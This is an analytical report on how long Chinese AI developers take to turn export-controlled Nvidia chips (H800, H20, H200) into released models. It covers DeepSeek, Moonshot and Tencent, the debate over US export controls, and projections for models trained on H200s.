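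Fitting such a large model onto H800s took extra engineering. The parameters and the accumulated corrections to them alone fill about 6 terabytes, the entire memory of 75 H800s. Moonshot spread them over 256 chips, but each chip still had too little memory left for the intermediate results of training. Its software recalculated some of these results when needed, stored others as 8-bit numbers, and moved the rest to the servers' ordinary memory while the chips kept working. Moonshot decided against DualPipe, DeepSeek's scheduling method, because it requires a second copy of the parameters.

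Moonshot could also build on DeepSeek's published work. K2's design is similar to V3's but has more experts. V3 sends each token to 1/32 of its experts, and K2 sends each to 1/48. In Moonshot's small-scale tests, this change cut the compute needed to reach the same prediction error by about 13%. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth on Chatbot Arena and first among models that anyone can download, although it had only a little over 3,000 votes.

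Moonshot again used H800 clusters to train Kimi K2.5, according to a company statement quoted in Glenn K. Lockwood's notes on *Kimi K2.5*. This fits the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), in which Moonshot says it reused K2's training infrastructure with minimal changes. The company took a copy of K2 from near the end of its pretraining and trained it on another 15 trillion tokens, this time of text and images. Together, the two rounds of training used about 1.8 times as much compute as V3.

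K2.5 came close to the best American models of the time in Moonshot's own tests. It scored 96.1% on a mathematics competition, where Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored 92.8% to 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard questions, it scored 30.1% without tools, and the others scored 30.8% to 37.5%.

Pretraining runs hardly changed in size from V3 to K2.5, and American runs were far larger. If xAI trained Grok 3 for three months on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, it used about 100 times as much compute as Moonshot used for K2. The Chinese developers improved their models mainly by finding better methods and by training their existing models further. A fixed stock of chips would produce this pattern, though three companies are too few to establish it.

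A developer's statement that it used H800s is good evidence that the chips came from the pre-control stock, but it doesn't show how long the developer had them. Moonshot could have rented or bought its H800s from another Chinese company in 2024 or 2025. The 20 to 27 months in the table therefore mostly show how long the chips remained useful, and Moonshot may have taken much less time to turn its chips into a model.

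### How long a chip design stays in use

Epoch AI measured how long each data-centre chip design was used for frontier models, counting from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It defined a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when it was published. Five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100 of 2017, had gone out of use for such models. They lasted a median of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs lasted a median of 2.6 years.

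The result depends on how Epoch decides that developers have finished with a chip. It treats a chip as retired if nobody has published a frontier model trained on it for seven months, because 95% of past gaps between such models were shorter than that. It leaves out chips that are still in use, which could make the median too low because those chips may turn out to last the longest. Epoch notes that using publication dates slightly overstates how long a chip was in use, since developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it.

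Epoch treats the A100 as retired. Nvidia launched it in May 2020, so the median lifespan would end in spring 2024 and the longest in November 2024. The H800 launched in March 2023, so its median end date would be early 2027, with a range from mid-2025 to September 2027. Since the H800 is a modified H100, its lifespan could also be counted from when the H100 went on sale in 2022, which would move the median end date to the second half of 2026.

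These dates are only a loose guide to China, because Chinese companies that can't buy better chips have reason to keep their old ones longer than American developers, who can replace them. The H800 models above also used too little compute to count as frontier models by Epoch's definition. Inflection-2 had already used about three times as much compute as K2 in 2023.

Epoch's figures for notable models of any size are more relevant here. Nine chip designs since the V100 had lifespans of 0.3 to 6.5 years in that data. The median was only 2.1 years because the larger sample includes many chips that few developers used. K2 came out 2.3 years after the H800's launch, and K2.5 almost three years after. If the H800 lasted as long as the longest-lived chip in that sample, developers would use it for notable models until September 2029.

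Chips can stay useful for research even after developers stop using them for their biggest models. DeepSeek ran trials for R1 on A100s more than two years after the US barred their sale to China.

### Chips that arrived after the rule

The largest known addition to the stock was the H20, which Nvidia could sell to China after October 2023. Omdia estimated about 230,000 Hopper chips each for Tencent and ByteDance in 2024, or 460,000 in total. If nearly all of them were H20s, they had the arithmetic performance of about 69,000 H800s, about two-thirds of the 105,000 H800s that Omdia estimated for Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba in 2023. Orders continued into 2025, and SemiAnalysis reported at the end of that January that DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s.

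A developer that trains a model entirely on H800s can also finish it sooner by moving the work of answering users' questions to H20s, as MiniMax did.

Estimates of smuggling vary too widely to establish how much it added. AI Frontiers cited a range of tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips for 2024, so the total could have been well below or above the roughly 200,000 A800s and H800s imported legally. Even the low end would have supplied several clusters as large as the one DeepSeek used for V3. Many smuggled chips were more useful for training than the H20.

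Chinese developers could also rent chips in other countries, but that probably doesn't explain the models in the table, because Nvidia made the H800 for China.

Huawei's Ascend chips were a fourth source. Baidu used them alongside Nvidia chips to train a very large model before the export controls began, so a Chinese developer that publishes no hardware details may not have trained on Nvidia chips alone.

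### What DeepSeek used for V4

DeepSeek released V4 as a preview in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, uses 13 billion for each token, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's, and Flash's took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that Pro was about three to six months behind the leading models on reasoning.

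DeepSeek's V3 report named its 2,048 H800s, but the chapters on infrastructure and pretraining in *DeepSeek-V4* do not name the training chips. Some accounts say DeepSeek cited H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C, but those chapters mention neither. DeepSeek does report there that it tested one of its communication methods on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The speedups it reports are for running models, including generating answers during reinforcement learning. The tests show that DeepSeek had adapted some of its software to Huawei's hardware, but not that it pretrained V4 on that hardware.

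DeepSeek could have trained V4 on its stockpiled chips despite the model's size. If 2,048 H800s worked at the same rate as they did on V3, they would take about 200 days to pretrain both versions of V4, less than the 16 months between the releases of V3 and V4. The 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek had would take about 41 days. The actual runs probably took longer, because sudden jumps in error forced DeepSeek to return to earlier checkpoints. DeepSeek also needed time for post-training, in which it trained a separate specialist model for each of several subjects, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

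For V3, DeepSeek sent each token to experts on at most four servers, partly because of the H800's slow links. It dropped that limit for V4. Newer, faster chips would explain the change, but so would better software. DeepSeek now divides the experts into small groups, so that the chips calculate for one group while data for the next is on its way. It found that communication took less time than calculation in V4, so slower links need not delay the work.

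The allegation that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, which the US had barred from China, first appeared in December 2025. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had relied on smuggled Blackwells to develop an upcoming model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025).

Two months later, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported a similar claim from an unnamed senior Trump administration official, who said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. The official thought that the chips were probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of their use. According to Deccan Herald's copy of the story, the official declined to explain how the government knew, and Nvidia declined to comment.

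The official did not name V4 in these accounts and expected the release as early as the following week, while V4 came out in April. V4 is still the most likely candidate, since it was DeepSeek's next major model. The US government may have intelligence that it can't publish, and the official's claim would strengthen The Information's report if the two had separate sources. But the official may have relied on the same information as The Information's sources. Officials who want to defend or tighten export controls also have an interest in showing that DeepSeek broke them.

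The same official predicted that DeepSeek would publicly claim to have used Huawei chips, Virginia Business reported. In April, hours after the preview, Huawei itself said that its chips had handled part of V4-Flash's training, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Huawei was in a position to know, but it was also advertising its products. The summary does not specify which part of the training Huawei meant, so it could have been anything from a short post-training stage to much of the pretraining.

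Huawei's statement does not contradict the American one, and no public statement accounts for all the chips used. DeepSeek could have trained Pro on Blackwells and some of Flash on Ascends, or used Blackwells for both and Ascends for one later stage. It could also have used H800s for much of the work.

A group that included Huawei later post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to the Shenzhen city government. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* takes this as evidence that Chinese chips can now handle this kind of training. But DeepSeek had already pretrained the model, so the group's work is not evidence of which chips DeepSeek used.

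The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reported that DeepSeek withheld V4 from American chipmakers before its release. This also doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, because chipmakers use early access to make a finished model run well on their hardware. Withholding it could give Huawei a head start with users even if DeepSeek had trained V4 entirely on Nvidia chips.

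### When the release date stops identifying the chips

Until early 2024, a Chinese developer training a leading model had few alternatives to the pre-control stock. Then H20s became available and, according to CSIS's industry sources, large-scale smuggling began. Among large models with known dates, Grok 3 took the least time from receiving chips to release, at five to nine months. A developer that received new chips in January 2024 and worked equally fast could have released a model by June.

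A release date alone is therefore strong evidence that a leading model was trained on the old stock only if the model came out by the middle of 2024. The cut-off is earlier for small models, because developers can train them within weeks. Tencent released Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 and said it had trained the model on H20s. It had therefore probably trained a large model on the newer chips by then, as the calculation shows was possible.

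After mid-2024, linking a model to the pre-control stock depends on what its developer disclosed. DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M1, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 can still be counted because their developers named the H800. A developer could name it falsely to hide illegal H100s, and newer chips may have helped with other work, so the later cases are somewhat less certain. V4's pretraining chapters don't name the H800, and the model may have come from at least three kinds of chip. Its release 30 months after H800 sales ended is therefore not evidence that H800s kept producing models for that long.

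## What the delay implies for export controls and for new chip supplies

The release of V3 and R1 around the start of 2025 is weak evidence that American export controls failed, though many commentators in the United States and China concluded that they had. If DeepSeek's H800s arrived legally, they did so under the 2022 rule, so the stricter rule of October 2023 could not have stopped a model made with them. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The time Chinese developers took to turn earlier chips into models gives a rough idea of when models trained on the H200 could appear.

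### Which rule V3 tested

In the CSIS study, Gregory Allen argues that DeepSeek's success was largely a delayed effect of the flawed 2022 rule. By the time officials stopped sales of the H800, the chips were already in China. If he is right, V3 is evidence against the 2022 rule but almost no evidence about whether the 2023 rule works.

Other developers' conversion times support him. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B each probably took between 7 and 14 months. Even if no restricted chip had entered China after October 2023, the loss would hardly have affected leading models before the second half of 2024. Commentators who judged the rule in January 2025 were looking at the first few months in which it could have had much effect.

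Allen's argument is less convincing about what a better 2022 rule would have achieved, because closing the loophole then would probably not have prevented a model like V3. Without H800s, DeepSeek would still have had High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, which predated the controls. At 40% utilisation, those chips could have performed V3's training computation in about a month. In practice, the run would have been slower and harder, because the A100 has no hardware for the 8-bit format DeepSeek used, and High-Flyer had designed the cluster's network for small models. But even at half that utilisation, it would have taken only about two months. DeepSeek would have had fewer chips for experiments, and V3 might have come out later or been weaker.

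A model trained on chips that arrived after October 2023 is a fairer test of the 2023 rule. The earliest good candidate is Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, if Tencent trained it on H20s. Its 52 billion active parameters and roughly 7 trillion training tokens imply about two-thirds of V3's training compute, and Tencent released it less than 13 months after Nvidia could have begun deliveries. If it did use H20s, the 2023 rule did not stop a large company from training a capable model on new, legal chips, though it made the work more expensive because each H20 does far less arithmetic than an H800.

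Allen disagrees with a second conclusion that some commentators drew from V3, that leading models no longer require huge numbers of advanced chips. He quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, who argues that when training becomes cheaper, companies spend the savings on smarter models and often increase their total spending. A developer with 100,000 chips can use DeepSeek's published methods too. Liang Wenfeng complained that his company's problem was chip bans, not money, which also suggests that DeepSeek would have used more chips if it could have bought them.

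### The case that hardware limits fail anyway

In *Whack-a-Chip*, written in late 2024, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley are much more pessimistic about the controls. They argue that better software makes hardware limits less and less meaningful, and that Chinese companies keep getting restricted chips.

The software argument starts from the methods in Tencent's code. Training partly with 16-bit numbers can be up to 2.5 times as fast as training with 32-bit numbers alone. A free program from Microsoft divides a model too large for one chip among many chips. A mixture-of-experts model reaches the same accuracy with less computation. With such methods, a chip below an export threshold can do work that once needed a chip above it.

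American developers use all these methods too, and on better chips, so software can help a Chinese developer reach a given level of capability without closing the gap with the leaders. If the controls are meant to keep China below a fixed level, steady improvements in software will eventually defeat them. But in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, described the aim as keeping as large a lead as possible, and software that everyone can use undermines that aim less.

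The argument about access is stronger. The Berkeley researchers list several ways to get chips despite the controls, including stockpiling before a ban, buying from resellers and smugglers, and renting. The *Financial Times*, which they cite, found that two Chinese companies under US sanctions, iFlytek and SenseTime, had used A100s through a cloud company called AI-Galaxy. Chinese companies can also buy chips that Nvidia designs to fall just below the limit. After the 2023 rule covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, Nvidia made a compliant version for China. The researchers expected this cycle of new rules and compliant chips to continue because the Chinese market is so valuable.

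They concluded that further limits on chips would not be enough to hold back Chinese AI. They suggested that the government define the uses of AI that threaten public safety and set tests for them. The government could then train its own models on limited hardware to learn what Chinese developers could achieve.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Allen wrote that export controls could at best slow and disrupt Chinese AI, and only if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC from offering a good alternative to Nvidia. If both conditions held, the American lead should have grown in 2025 and 2026 as Chinese developers reached the limits of their old chips. *Whack-a-Chip* implies that Chinese developers would keep finding chips and that the lead would not grow much.

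Two estimates from Epoch AI, which Allen cites, imply that Chinese models would have trailed by about 21 months in autumn 2026 if the two sides had started level in October 2023 and no new chips had reached China. Better algorithms and model designs contribute a factor of about 3 a year to AI progress, and growing computing resources contribute a factor of 4.6. A developer that gets no new chips has only the first factor, while a leader has both, for a combined factor of 13.8 a year. After three years, the developer with the fixed stock has improved 27-fold, a level the leader reached after about 15 months, or 21 months earlier.

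The estimated gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than 21 months. Allen judged V3 and R1 broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, which puts them about six months behind. According to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from November 2026, researchers in both countries estimated that American models led by roughly six months. In April, DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind on reasoning. These figures are rough and come from different people, so they could miss a change of a few months, but the gap clearly did not grow to 21.

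One reason is that Chinese developers still got access to new chips, some of them outside China. The think tank IFP, whose estimates the *Journal* cites, calculated that Chinese companies got about 24% of their AI computing power in 2026 by renting Nvidia chips in other countries and another 22% from smuggled chips. If those estimates are right, nearly half of their computing power came through routes that the 2023 rule allowed or failed to stop. The Berkeley researchers correctly predicted that these routes would stay open. Allen's condition on smuggling was not met, so his forecast for well-enforced controls remains untested.

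The calculation also assumes that training runs cannot grow while the stock of chips is fixed. A run on all 50,000 of the H800s that Omdia estimated for Tencent would have used 24 times as many chips as V3's, equal to about two years of growth at a factor of 4.6 a year. Published Chinese runs grew much more slowly: V4-Pro came 16 months after V3 and used three times as much compute for pretraining. Chinese developers seem to have kept up mainly through better methods and more post-training, and a follower can save time by adopting ideas that the leaders have already tested. This evidence favours *Whack-a-Chip*'s emphasis on software.

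High chip prices, however, are evidence that software is not a good substitute for hardware, because few companies would otherwise pay them. By the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000, or over $110,000 per chip) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

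The House Select Committee on China (2025) called the controls highly effective in a letter to the commerce secretary opposing H200 sales, and cited DeepSeek's reported reliance on smuggled chips as a sign of desperation. But smuggling that supplies a fifth of China's computing power also shows that many chips get past the controls. Both can be true if smuggled chips are expensive and hard to get but still arrive in large numbers.

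In a recent study, researchers found numerical patterns in the parameters of leading downloadable Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported. This would strengthen the claims that DeepSeek and others have used Blackwells, but it would not prove smuggling, because Chinese companies could legally rent restricted Nvidia chips abroad after the Trump administration shelved an earlier rule in May 2025. Whether the chips were smuggled or rented, a model trained on them does not show what the older stockpiled chips can do.

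A better test of the controls may be under way. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring foreign data centres to get a licence before leasing significant amounts of restricted Nvidia computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get one or end the leases. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. The rule exempts commercial uses such as social media, and the *Journal* notes that ByteDance and Alibaba rent chips in Malaysia for such businesses and also build advanced models. Some operators of small data centres may also find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China.

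If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips and replaced none, their computing power would fall by about a quarter. At the growth rate Epoch estimated, a developer would recover that loss in a little over two months. The effect on future growth would matter more, because companies could no longer expand abroad.

This rule should also work faster than a ban on sales, which leaves buyers with the chips they already own. But it won't delay the release of models that developers have already trained. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training ended, so the effect of losing chips in February 2027 might not be visible until that summer or autumn.

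### The H200, from approval to delivery

Washington had opened a new supply route while it was closing another. President Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. A rule published on 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Independent US laboratories had to test the chips, and shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers.

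IFP (2026) estimated in March that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. That many chips would have about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make that year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security granted licences fairly quickly. By 11 May, it had approved 21 applications for 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the number requested, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*. The total covers H200s and a comparable AMD chip. It includes 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu.

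Deliveries took much longer, and none of the H200s had arrived by May (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Part of the delay came from negotiating the terms. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for their views. This account comes from a congressional committee's summary of his testimony, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

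The longer delay was in Beijing, where the government wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. On 18 August the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the previous few weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which summarized the report, adds that the United States had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 each. Beijing wanted them to keep the remaining chips outside the mainland, for example in Hong Kong.

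Eight months had then passed since Trump's announcement. xAI may have taken less time than that to turn 100,000 delivered chips into Grok 3.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited by CNA, and several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Beijing had not approved imports in large volumes. The Information had reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, that companies could use them for training, and that officials wanted more inference to run on Chinese chips.

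The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips. The dealers' price a year earlier was about $37,500 per H200, including its share of the server, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy 64,000. Sales in earlier quarters can't account for the difference, since very few H200s had reached Hong Kong by mid-July. Nvidia may have moved chips to Hong Kong before it could count them as sold, or the two sources may have overstated the number. The revenue fits much better with the other part of the report, since six companies with 10,000 chips each would have 60,000.

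Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, confirmed the halt on 17 November but gave no reason for it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) said the halt cast doubt on the future of the whole arrangement. Three days later, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits, so the halt does not seem to have been the first step towards a new American ban.

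### When models trained on H200s could appear

The first known batches of H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent between mid-July and mid-August 2026. The table applies earlier conversion times to chips that arrived in mid-August.

| Earlier model | Conversion time | Release date if the H200s took as long |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 5 to 9 months | January to May 2027 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 6.5 to 13.5 months | March to October 2027 |
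| Llama 3.1 405B | Probably 7 to 13 months | March to September 2027 |
| GPT-4 | 9 to 14 months | May to October 2027 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 to 21 months | October 2027 to May 2028 |

The full range is January 2027 to May 2028, or 13 to 29 months after the American approval. The middle of the table is the best guide for ByteDance and Tencent, because xAI had ten times as many chips and put unusual effort into speed, while DeepSeek spent much of V3's conversion time on a new model design, which a company with a finished design could avoid. A large new model from ByteDance or Tencent would most likely appear between March and October 2027. Tencent's record with the H20, under 13 months, is consistent with this.

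Ten thousand H200s are enough to train a substantial model. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so at 40% utilisation these chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. That is three times what DeepSeek needed to pretrain V4-Pro and slightly less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. It is only a tenth of what xAI, by the same calculation, had available for Grok 3, released in February 2025. The companies would need roughly their full allowance of 100,000 chips to train on that scale.

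Several things could make the work faster than in the past. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper family as the H800 and H20, so both companies have engineers and software ready for it. ByteDance had already trained on more than 10,000 chips at once. The H200's links are not slowed like the H800's, so developers do not need some of the workarounds that DeepSeek did. The companies can also reuse text they cleaned for earlier models. xAI's experience with Colossus suggests that installation need not take many months.

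A company could also use the chips to improve an existing model. DeepSeek and MiniMax built R1 and M1 from existing models, in final stages that took three weeks or less. ByteDance or Tencent could therefore have released a model partly trained on H200s before the end of 2026. Such a release would show that the chips were working, but not how soon a company could train a new large model on them.

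Power should not be a serious obstacle for the first batches. When Colossus had 200,000 chips, it needed about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10,000 H200s would need about 15 megawatts, which is modest for companies of this size.

Import permits are a bigger problem. A company with 10,000 chips has to decide whether to start a run immediately or wait for enough chips to train a larger model. Waiting made some sense in August, when more shipments seemed likely. It became much riskier after Nvidia's halt, although the chips already in Hong Kong could still provide a second batch. Larger runs also take longer to prepare and complete. Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B took 78 days, which would be a reasonable minimum for a run of that size on fewer chips.

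Serving customers could also take up some of the H200s' time. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips in inference should limit this, as should a large order of weaker Nvidia chips that comply with the export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion. If these cards can handle inference, the companies can keep more H200s for training, as MiniMax did with its H800s once it had H20s. The order also fits *Whack-a-Chip*'s prediction that Chinese companies would keep buying whatever Nvidia could sell below the limit.

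Outsiders may never be able to check the projection. By Omdia's estimates, the Hopper chips that Tencent received in 2023 and 2024 had the arithmetic performance of about 84,500 H800s, if nearly all of the 2024 chips were H20s. Another 10,000 H200s would add only 12%, and Tencent could easily spread them across many projects. Unless Tencent names the H200 as the training chip for a particular model, outsiders won't be able to measure a conversion time.

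DeepSeek may have received a larger batch earlier. According to an unverified investor transcript from May 2026, the company has about 20,000 H100-class chips, most of them only one or two months old. If that is accurate, most of the chips arrived in March or April, too late to be used for much of V4's pretraining. DeepSeek would have a new model between August 2026 and January 2027 if it used the chips as quickly as xAI did for Grok 3, or between May 2027 and January 2028 if it took as long as it did for V3. It would have about ten times as many chips as in the V3 cluster, and could repeat V3's entire training in about six days.

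The transcript conflicts with SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 20,000 H800s and H100s. If most of the 20,000 chips in the transcript were new, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 older ones of that class. One of the two figures is probably wrong, unless DeepSeek had sold chips or lost access to some in the meantime. The new chips can't have been licensed H200s, since none had arrived by May. They could have been smuggled or rented, or been Chinese chips that the speaker considered equal to the H100.

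The chips in Hong Kong would matter far more than any of these batches. If there really are 600,000, that is about three times the number of A800s and H800s that Chinese companies imported before October 2023. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that Hong Kong lacks the power to run them. At Colossus's ratio of power to chips, they would need about 900 megawatts. Their conversion time will begin only when Beijing lets them into the mainland or the owners find data centres elsewhere. If a large batch reached working data centres in January 2027 and conversion took as long as it has in the past, the first new large models trained on it would appear between June 2027 and October 2028.
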